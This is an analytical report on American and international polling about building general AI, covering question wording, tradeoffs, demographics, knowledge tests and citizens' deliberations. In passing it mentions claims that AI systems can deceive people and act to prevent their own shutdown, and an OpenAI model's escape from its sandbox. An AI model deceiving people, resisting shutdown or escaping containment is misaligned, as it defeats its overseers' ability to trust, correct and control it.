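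High scorers were also more enthusiastic about many of the benefits. Among them, 91% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Low scorers thus tended to give weaker answers on both sides, as one would expect from people who had not thought much about the subject.

This result is partly due to the test, though. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Both facts are reasons to worry, so some of the high scorers were bound to be worried. But among respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect that teaching people about AI would remove their concern, though the effect would depend on what they learn.

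### Do campaign groups get different answers?

Several of the surveys most often quoted against general AI come from organisations that want limits on it. On comparable questions, their results are close to those of independent pollsters.

In 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between caution and speed. TIME published the results, and Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024) reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach". The poll described this approach as one that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit, which is rather leading wording. But independent pollsters found about as much support for caution in 2025, in the Axios poll and in the Fox News poll that Balara described, where the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China.

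In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute reported that 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down. That summer, only 49% of AIMS respondents said development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were unsure. Both organisations were sympathetic to restraint, so wording explains the gap better than sponsorship does. The AI Policy Institute asked what people would prefer, while AIMS asked how they judged the present pace. By 2026, independent pollsters were finding that 63% or more thought development was too fast, and TechRadar reports 71% from an Economist poll by YouGov.

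Campaign groups have more influence over which questions get asked. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would reject an off switch if they had to give up nothing for it. The institute adds that the pattern holds across different framings, but it chose all of them.

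They also choose which results to repeat. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a finding that 77% of voters want government to do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, based on a university survey of all adults, reports that 65% think government has done too little. Both are large majorities, but someone who read only the memo would overestimate the majority by perhaps ten points.

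### What would people give up?

Some questions mention a drawback. Quinnipiac, for example, found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But 77% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most respondents gave up little by accepting slower development.

AP-NORC's ranking of priorities puts human control and workers at the top and innovation and competition with China at the bottom, but people rated each priority separately and could call all of them important. Ortutay and Sanders report that most adults also rated growing the economy as highly important. Supporters of general AI argue that the economy will grow through AI innovation, but many respondents evidently did not connect the two.

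Competition with other countries is the drawback that politicians mention most. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Another 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Gallup found that 79% considered it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, which is close to the 77% in Pew's survey who thought leading was at least somewhat important. Most Americans want their country to lead, but many of them don't feel strongly about it.

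Respondents to Gallup's poll still preferred to keep safety rules, even if development slowed. Gallup did not ask which rules. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure. Someone who believes China already leads might see less to lose from a slowdown, or might be more anxious to catch up.

An experiment that makes people choose between whole packages is a tougher test. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or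 international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates how people chose when they had to decide between the two, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In the other 57%, the gap comes to

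$$\frac{12}{0.57} \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

which means that just over 60% of choices went to safety and just under 40% to innovation.

That is a clear preference, and it was among the strongest in the United States, but the margin is much narrower than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9%. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, though a narrower margin makes sense. While nearly everyone accepts a safety rule when the alternative is no rule, a substantial minority chooses innovation when a proposal offers it instead.

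American respondents also preferred government rules to rules written by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Campaigners who want a ban by treaty therefore can't cite this result as evidence that Americans prefer international rules, although it doesn't show that Americans would oppose such a ban.

The experiment also measured how carelessly people answered. To pass an attention check, respondents had to ignore a question's apparent topic and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 43.5% of Americans failed. Across all countries, people picked the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time and the second 44%. That gap of about 12 points is a little over half the 21-point gap between safety and innovation. Each aim appeared equally often in both positions, so this habit did not favour either of them. People who passed the check had slightly stronger preferences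 than the full sample, so careless answers probably hid some of the support for safety.

Participants in the experiment could not choose to leave AI unregulated, and none of the proposals would have stopped general AI. The Bryson Gillette survey comes closer to testing whether people want general AI built, because it asked them to judge reasons for and against building advanced systems. For expert-level AI, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, while 64% said the most persuasive risk, that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways, was a good reason not to. For superhuman AI, the strongest benefit and the strongest risks were almost level, at 67% and 66%.

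Many people therefore see good reasons on both sides, so they could still change their minds. Asking them to wait ten more years for a cancer treatment in exchange for a safer system would test their caution much more than asking about slower development. A ban might delay the benefit that most people found persuasive, unless narrow tools could provide it.

### How much does the subject matter to people?

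In 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

A person who tells a pollster that AI could threaten human survival may believe it and still rarely think about it. YouGov's question about concern over extinction did not separate how likely respondents thought extinction was, how bad they thought it would be and how anxious they felt. Quinnipiac's 2026 question about concern has the same problem, so the 38% who were "very concerned" do not necessarily worry about it often.

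AI has become much more prominent since 2023. By autumn 2025, about half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had thought with some frequency about its long-term effects on society. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI.

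But these questions mention AI, and it's easy to agree that something is urgent when a pollster asks about it. A voter might call AI regulation very urgent and then name five other problems first. To learn where AI ranks beside prices, health care or immigration, the pollster has to make people choose from a list of issues, or ask for the country's most important problem without mentioning AI.

In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 53% of voters said AI had not made much difference to their lives, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them. People usually care less about an issue that has barely affected them than about the cost of food. AI could quickly become a higher priority if more people lost work to it. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will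 take jobs, including his own.

Even voters who care strongly about AI may not know which party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, while 39% trusted neither.

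## Who opposes general AI and who welcomes it?

In the United States, men, younger adults, technology workers and daily users of AI are the most willing to see general AI built. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 66% of those "bought in" to superhuman AI were men, 39% were aged 18 to 34 and 22% worked in technology. Of those not bought in, 55% were women and 45% were aged 55 or older.

These figures describe the make-up of each camp, but they also imply roughly how each sex divides. About 16% of adults were bought in, so if men are half of all adults, the share of men who were bought in is

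$$\frac{0.66 \times 16\%}{0.5} \approx 21\%$$

By the same calculation, 11% of women accepted superhuman AI on the companies' present course, so men were about twice as likely to accept it. Most men had reservations too. About 58% of men and 70% of women were not convinced.

Education matters less. People who accepted expert-level AI were more likely than average to have a college degree, while those who did not accept it were about as educated as adults overall. But in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over, Anthropic (2026) found that people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried about AI displacing jobs than people with a high school education or less.

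### Young adults have become as worried as their elders

Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* gives results by age for the yearly question about AI in daily life. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
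| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped in every age group in 2023. The national figure has hardly changed since then, but only because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

Whether older people seem more negative about AI than younger people depends on the question. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. A negative effect was expected by 47% of under-30s, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. But in Pew's survey that summer, the oldest group was the most concerned. Hardly any older people are excited about AI (4% in Pew's survey), so a person who is only slightly uneasy will choose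 "more concerned". Annenberg let people answer that good and bad effects would balance, and 37% of the oldest group did.

Young adults are also pessimistic about harms that even narrow AI tools could cause. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of them expected AI to harm employment and 67% expected it to harm the environment, compared with 50% and 35% of the oldest group. Their worry about such harms may be why they can be gloomy about AI in daily life and still make up a large share of the supporters of superhuman AI. But Bryson Gillette interviewed people in autumn 2025, partway through the latest rise in concern, and young adults may have become less supportive since.

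### The party gap is mostly about pace and regulation

In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Four months earlier, YouGov had found a much smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying so. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have changed some Republicans' minds between the polls, but the comparison is weak evidence of a change because the two pollsters used different samples and questions.

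General feelings about AI differ much less by party. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of a Pew analysis, reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Annenberg's 2026 survey suggests that the parties disagree more about regulation. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% against 58%), but only 5 points more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country.

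Part of that disagreement is probably about who is in office. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively when Pew asked in March 2025. In February 2026 Pew again found Democrats more sceptical of the government's ability to do so. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes this as a reversal. Many Democrats apparently want rules but do not expect this government to write them well.

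Even so, party is not a good guide to who rejects general AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who supported neither kind of system had about the same ideological mix as the whole population. Supporters of superhuman AI leaned Republican, but the "ambiguous" group leaned Democratic. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

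### Why do people who know more and people who say they know more disagree?

High scorers on Bryson Gillette's knowledge test were the most worried about advanced AI, but self-described experts and daily users were unusually open to unrestricted development. The test listed abilities, such as translating correctly or running a successful company. Respondents said whether AI already had each ability, would gain it within a certain number of years or would never have it. They could also say they were not sure. The firm scored the answers out of 16 using its own key. A score of 12 or more counted as high (24% of the sample), 8 to 11 as moderate (61%) and 7 or less as low (15%).

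| Test score | Not bought in to expert-level AI | Not bought in to superhuman AI | Bought in to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71% as published, probably about 62% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate | 58% | 64% | 15% |
| Low | 45% | 49% | 23% |

The published 71% must be a mistake, because the three groups of high scorers would then add up to 109%. The figure for the whole sample was 57%, which makes it possible to estimate the correct one:

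$$\frac{57 - 0.61 \times 58 - 0.15 \times 45}{0.24} \approx 62$$

With 62%, the three groups add up to 100%. High scorers were therefore only slightly more reluctant than moderate scorers about expert-level AI, but clearly more reluctant about superhuman AI.

High scorers and self-described experts are largely different people, which explains most of the puzzle. About 80% of high scorers said they had only a basic or working knowledge of AI. Nearly half of high scorers were 55 or older, whereas self-described experts were often younger men. The self-described experts also made predictions similar to those of low scorers. A quarter of the self-described experts thought that something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers.

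Some self-described experts may know a lot that the test did not cover, such as how to build AI systems. Others may have overrated their expertise, or agreed with any statement they were shown, including the one supporting unrestricted development.

The test shows that the people who know least about what AI can do are not the most opposed to building it, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worried. High scorers were older, and older people were more reluctant anyway. The test also rewarded definite answers, so someone who was "not sure" what AI can do, and was probably also not sure how dangerous it is, would look both ignorant and unworried. Two of the abilities it covered, deception and resistance to shutdown, are also closely tied to worry about AI. Rescoring the test without those two items and comparing people of the same age would show how much of the pattern remains.

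In every survey that measured frequency of use, frequent users viewed AI more favourably. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one, while among non-users 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Experience may reassure people, but people who dislike AI also avoid it. Anthropic suggests that heavy users' lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

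About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI daily both at work and at home. They were much less likely than others to want AI development slowed or stopped, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents.

### Other countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and again uses the question about AI in daily life. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country.

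National income explains little of the variation in concern between countries. Concern is very low in South Korea, which is rich, and Brazilians are about as worried as Australians, though Brazil is much poorer. Low concern in a poorer country may also mean people have not heard much about AI. Only 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 53% of Japanese.

Trust in government seems a more promising explanation. ISCA, the Singapore accountants' institute, reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country. The global average was 54%, with Indonesia at 76% and Singapore at 81%. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), people who were more excited about AI also tended to have more trust in those who would regulate it.

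But enthusiasm may make people trusting, rather than trust making them enthusiastic. American politics also gives reason to doubt that trust strongly reduces concern. Republicans trusted the country's regulation far more than Democrats did in spring 2025, but a few months later they were just as concerned about AI as Democrats were.

Exposure predicts enthusiasm for AI better within countries than between them. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that heavy internet users were more enthusiastic, while women, older adults and people with less education were more concerned. People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI, yet some of those countries are among the most worried.

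China is not among Pew's 25 countries. In the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but that figure doesn't measure what people in China want. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, of which 8.4% covered China and 28.3% the United States. Artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies.

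### Many Swedes do not expect general AI at all

People who think general AI will never exist have little reason to form an opinion about building it. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited 4,046 randomly selected Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Roughly one in eight expected this within ten years, while 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs.

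More people (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job, so at least 5% of respondents must have expected the first without the second. They may have imagined a machine that could outwit a government but couldn't do some manual jobs, such as repairing boilers, and those beliefs are consistent.

The question's wording probably lowered the 28.4% figure. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but when asked about the full automation of all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. Since a change of wording shifted specialists' estimates by almost 70 years, asking the Swedish public about mental tasks would probably have changed their answer too.

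In the 2025 American survey, three quarters of respondents expected expert-level AI, but they answered a year later than the Swedes and after a briefing, and the definition did not require the system to do every job. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the questions and dates more than the countries.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. About 47% were optimists, who mostly expected benefits and few harms. Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of this group expected medical advances, but 65% also expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% expected little benefit or harm. Swedes with more education were more often optimists. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic, the opposite of what the American surveys would suggest.

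### Specialists and the public

People can disagree about what will happen with general AI or about what would be desirable, and surveys that compare specialists with the public usually measure only predictions.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

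According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, the public sample was an opt-in panel of 10,980 people, weighted to match the population, while the 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public said they did not know, and the researchers left them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of all adults. When the pollster asked a new sample in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, so the public may be moving towards the staff's view.

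Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups thus seem to reason similarly about AI's effects on jobs, though they expect progress at very different speeds. If progress is as fast as the staff expect, many more people may come to fear unemployment. The results don't show whether either group wants that progress. Anthropic's staff chose to work for a company that builds such systems, so they are a poor guide to what most AI researchers believe.

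In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found the reverse, with AI researchers and the public having similar expectations but different wishes. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The two groups' forecasts of when such AI would exist did not differ significantly. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17% of researchers, and 59% of researchers disagreed. Among the public, 66% favoured immediate regulation, while researchers were split almost evenly.

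The result doesn't apply directly to general AI, because a system could be general without feeling anything, and someone might oppose AI that can suffer because they don't want it to suffer. But it does show that specialists and the public can share a forecast and still disagree about what to build. Similarly, many high scorers on Bryson Gillette's knowledge test expected superhuman AI but had not accepted it. Of these high scorers, 77% thought someone would develop it, and 72% were not bought in to it. Low scorers were less likely to expect it and less likely to object.

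## What reasons do people give in their own words?

When people explain their worries about AI in their own words, they mostly mention jobs, losing skills and closeness to one another, and whether anyone can control it. Few mention extinction. In most of the studies, researchers asked about "AI" rather than general AI, so the answers mix objections to today's chatbots with objections to the systems that companies hope to build next.

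### Three collections of free answers

In a survey published in September 2025, Pew asked people to rate the risks and benefits of AI for society and then write their main reason. Digital Watch's *Americans fear AI will weaken creativity and human connections* reports a sample of over 5,000 American adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57% rated the risks as high. Of these, 27% wrote that AI would erode human abilities and connections, 18% that it would harm accurate information, 17% that people might not be able to control it, and 11% that criminals and others would abuse it. Job loss is not among the four reasons Pew describes.

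In a smaller study (*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, 2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 330 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person wrote a few sentences about their fears and hopes. Software grouped sentences with similar meanings, and two researchers checked the groups, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into themes. Fewer jobs was the largest theme, with 144 mentions, followed by better medicine and other social services (74), irresponsible use (66), saving time on routine tasks (65) and misinformation (55). According to the abstract, the public fears AI getting out of control, but that fear is not one of the five largest themes.

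The biggest collection of reasons in people's own words is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, from the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted within a week. Claude conducted the interviews, asking people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude also sorted the answers, giving each person one main hope but as many concerns as they had raised.

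Unreliable answers were the most common concern, at 27%, followed by jobs and the economy (22%), human autonomy (22%) and declining mental skills (16%). About 7% raised what Anthropic calls existential risk, which includes uncontrollable or superintelligent AI. Anthropic has an interest in the results, since it sells the product used to conduct the interviews. All respondents already used that product, and the question about hopes came first. Still, the company published many complaints, including some about Claude.

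### What people object to

Worries about lost work tend to be concrete. A participant in Moreira and colleagues' study thought companies would prefer AI because of "not needing to provide benefits like health insurance or time off". An unemployed American told Anthropic's interviewer that cars had once replaced horses, and "now people are afraid that they're the horses". About 18% of the people Anthropic interviewed discussed losing work or income to AI, but only 4% had seen it happen. Even so, concern about jobs and the economy predicted people's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern.

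"Control" means several things in these answers. A man in his sixties told Pew that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about government and could also apply to narrow tools. A software engineer told Anthropic, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. A Japanese student worried that Claude was shaping the student's own opinions. Anthropic's 22% for autonomy includes people who feel passive or whose employers force them to use AI, so the share who feared losing control of the AI systems themselves is much smaller.

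Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, also brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to Ortutay and Sanders. These mentions don't show that the films caused the worry, since people may cite them only because they are the quickest way to describe it.

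People who fear that AI will weaken skills often like using it. An Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI was wonderful for some purposes but could make people lazy and "create a lack of personal connections". In Anthropic's Public Record survey, 56% of Americans were worried about becoming unable to think without AI. Yet only about a fifth of this group would feel much disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with a third of those who were not worried. Many of those who worry are presumably thinking of other people, such as children, or of the future.

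Some people feel that AI makes human effort pointless, even if nobody loses income. A Colombian who had been known as an excellent writer in Spanish told Anthropic's interviewer, "Today — why waste the time? Just use AI." *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% agreed with the statement that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human, and 59% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Only about 26% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits. So at least about a third of the sample expected AI to cross such boundaries but did not agree that creating it is wrong whatever the benefits.

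Complaints about concentrated power usually come with distrust of the people building AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". An Australian marketer asked Anthropic's interviewer, "How do you develop something responsibly when you have yet to understand its capabilities?" Polls suggest that such distrust is very common. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. In the Public Record survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. Someone who objects mainly to the companies might accept general AI built by a public laboratory.

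Others object that nobody asked them. *AI: the growing UK pushback*, by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults. Most thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and the researchers question whether people in that position can meaningfully consent to it. Theusch expressed the same helplessness, saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

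### What people hope for

Curing disease is the most popular hope when people choose from a list. In the Public Record survey, 48% of Americans put it among their top three out of 17 hopes, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. It was also the most popular reason to develop expert-level AI in Bryson Gillette's survey, at 83%, ahead of wider access to education and health care (75%) and economic growth (70%).

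People who answer in their own words are more likely to talk about their own time. Pew found that 25% of Americans rated AI's benefits as high. Of these, 41% gave efficiency as the main reason and 23% mentioned expanded abilities, a category that includes faster medical research. The largest group of Claude users (19%) wanted to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty, including a Polish software engineer who hoped that faster progress in AI would help find a cure for "my daughter's neural disorder".

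Bryson Gillette asked about "curing diseases" with expert-level AI and "ending disease, aging, and death" with superhuman AI. Only 58% called the second a good reason for development, 25 points below the figure for the first. General reluctance about superhuman AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because nearly equal shares called competing with other countries a good reason to develop each kind of AI (60% and 59%). Many people who want cures may not want to abolish ageing and death.

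Saving time on emails and reports doesn't obviously require general AI, and neither do many medical uses, so someone who likes AI for these reasons may have no interest in general AI.

### Why lists and free answers give different rankings

The table compares how often some reasons came up in four studies. The Pew figures cover only people who rated the risks as high. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

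| Reason for concern | Pew Research Center, free answers | Anthropic interviews, free answers | Anthropic Public Record, list | Bryson Gillette, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work | – | 22% | 64% | 61% |
| Weaker skills | 27%, including relationships | 16% | 56% | – |
| Loss of control | 17% | 7%, including extinction | – | 66% |
| Extinction | – | 7%, including loss of control | – | 66% |
| Concentration of power | – | – | – | 65% |

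People answering freely give the reasons that come to mind, while a list prompts them with reasons they would not have thought of. The briefing in Bryson Gillette's survey probably prompted respondents in a similar way. In that column, the 61% for lost work refers to expert-level AI, and the other three figures refer to superhuman AI.

Respondents judged whether each risk was a good reason not to build the system, so someone could think extinction very unlikely and still consider it an excellent reason to stop. The 23% who called possible extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI presumably thought it too unlikely to count, or misread the question.

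Lists also tend to make the differences between reasons look smaller. The six risks of expert-level AI in Bryson Gillette's survey all scored between 59% and 64%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so their order means very little. Pew's four main reasons ranged from 11% to 27%, partly because each person had to give one main reason.

In the Public Record survey, anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale counted as worried, so the 64% who worried about jobs include people who were only slightly concerned. Anthropic notes that this figure can't be compared with the 48% who hoped for curing disease, because respondents could choose only three hopes.

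Reasons rank higher when they are grouped into broad categories. Pew put lost skills and lost connections in one category, which came first. Anthropic's interview study split similar answers into declining mental skills (16%), loss of meaning and creativity (12%) and harm to wellbeing, including loneliness (11%). Some people raised more than one of these, so a combined category would have scored between 16% and 39%. Above 27%, it would have been the study's most common concern.

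The gap between agreeing with a worry and naming it as a top issue is wider still. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

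In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had groups of conservatives and liberals turn dials to show how they felt about messages on AI risk as they heard them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends that campaigns start with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, move on to an OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox, and leave catastrophe until last. The test measured what persuades people to support safety rules, so it isn't neutral evidence of what they already believed. But the recommended order fits the free answers, in which everyday harms come up more often than extinction.

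### Are people more afraid of AI or of other people?

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 to choose which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% said neither would happen. In the Public Record survey, Americans likewise chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

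Many of those who feared human misuse of AI more than AI itself must still have been uneasy about AI systems, since 73% in the same poll were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated loss of control as highly as any other risk, though only after the briefing on superhuman AI.

People who mainly fear misuse may have less reason to reject general AI as a goal, since tighter control over who can use it might be enough to address their concern. But if nobody can keep a very capable system away from people who would misuse it, the same fear becomes a reason not to build it. Quinnipiac did not ask respondents which of these views they held.

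### What happens when people hear experts and deliberate?

In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to resemble the population questions experts and makes joint recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people met for four days in November 2025. They heard from a professor at the centre, two members of parliament and a speaker from another organisation. They then chose five issues and voted on the wording of 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and secure funding for AI research.

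The participants summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They wanted to limit AI's ability to make decisions by itself, and wanted everyone to be free not to use it. None of their proposals would stop anyone from building general AI. In a questionnaire at the end, they reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before.

That improvement may have come from learning about AI, or from spending four days with people who work on it. The report describes no comparison group. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so few can have felt pushed by the organisers. But the agenda was how Switzerland should handle AI, and a group that spends four days on that question will naturally propose rules and institutions. The group's demand for limits on autonomy conflicts with AGI as OpenAI defines it ("highly autonomous" systems), but not with a very capable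 system that only gives advice.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports a similar result for AI agents. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts online and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During the discussions they became open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in agents were partners in the project, though academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

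Other deliberations were even further from the question of general AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 that did have control groups, but it was about a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) worked with local communities on when AI serves the public good, using examples such as facial recognition in policing and AI in social care, and participants helped develop four expectations for the use of AI. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) ran a dialogue for the British government about AI skills, which lasted about 13.5 hours per person.

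In the Swiss and Stanford cases, deliberation made people more willing to accept AI under certain conditions. None of these groups debated whether to reject general AI, so it is unknown whether deliberation would make people more or less willing to do so. A fair test would let people hear the arguments for general AI, for narrow tools and against both, then compare their views with those of a similar group that had not taken part.

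### How far do these groups represent everyone else?

The people in Anthropic's 80,508 interviews were not a representative sample of the public, because they had chosen to use Claude and then agreed to talk to it. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points for a group that size, but it does not account for this self-selection. More interviewees worried that AI was too restricted (12%) than raised existential risk (7%). That is roughly what one would expect from keen users, and it should not be taken as the balance of public opinion.

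The Swiss assembly began with a random sample of 7,000 addresses. Only 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them, or 2.5% of those invited, were available for all four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A weighted draw corrected much of the difference in education, but it could not correct for the volunteers being interested enough in AI to give up two weekends.

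Asking people to speak rather than write can put off a different set of people. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 American adults and found widespread concern alongside an appreciation of AI's potential. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would tell the heads of AI companies, and warns that the participants do not represent the country. Such a study, like Anthropic's, would miss people who dislike AI enough to refuse to talk to it.

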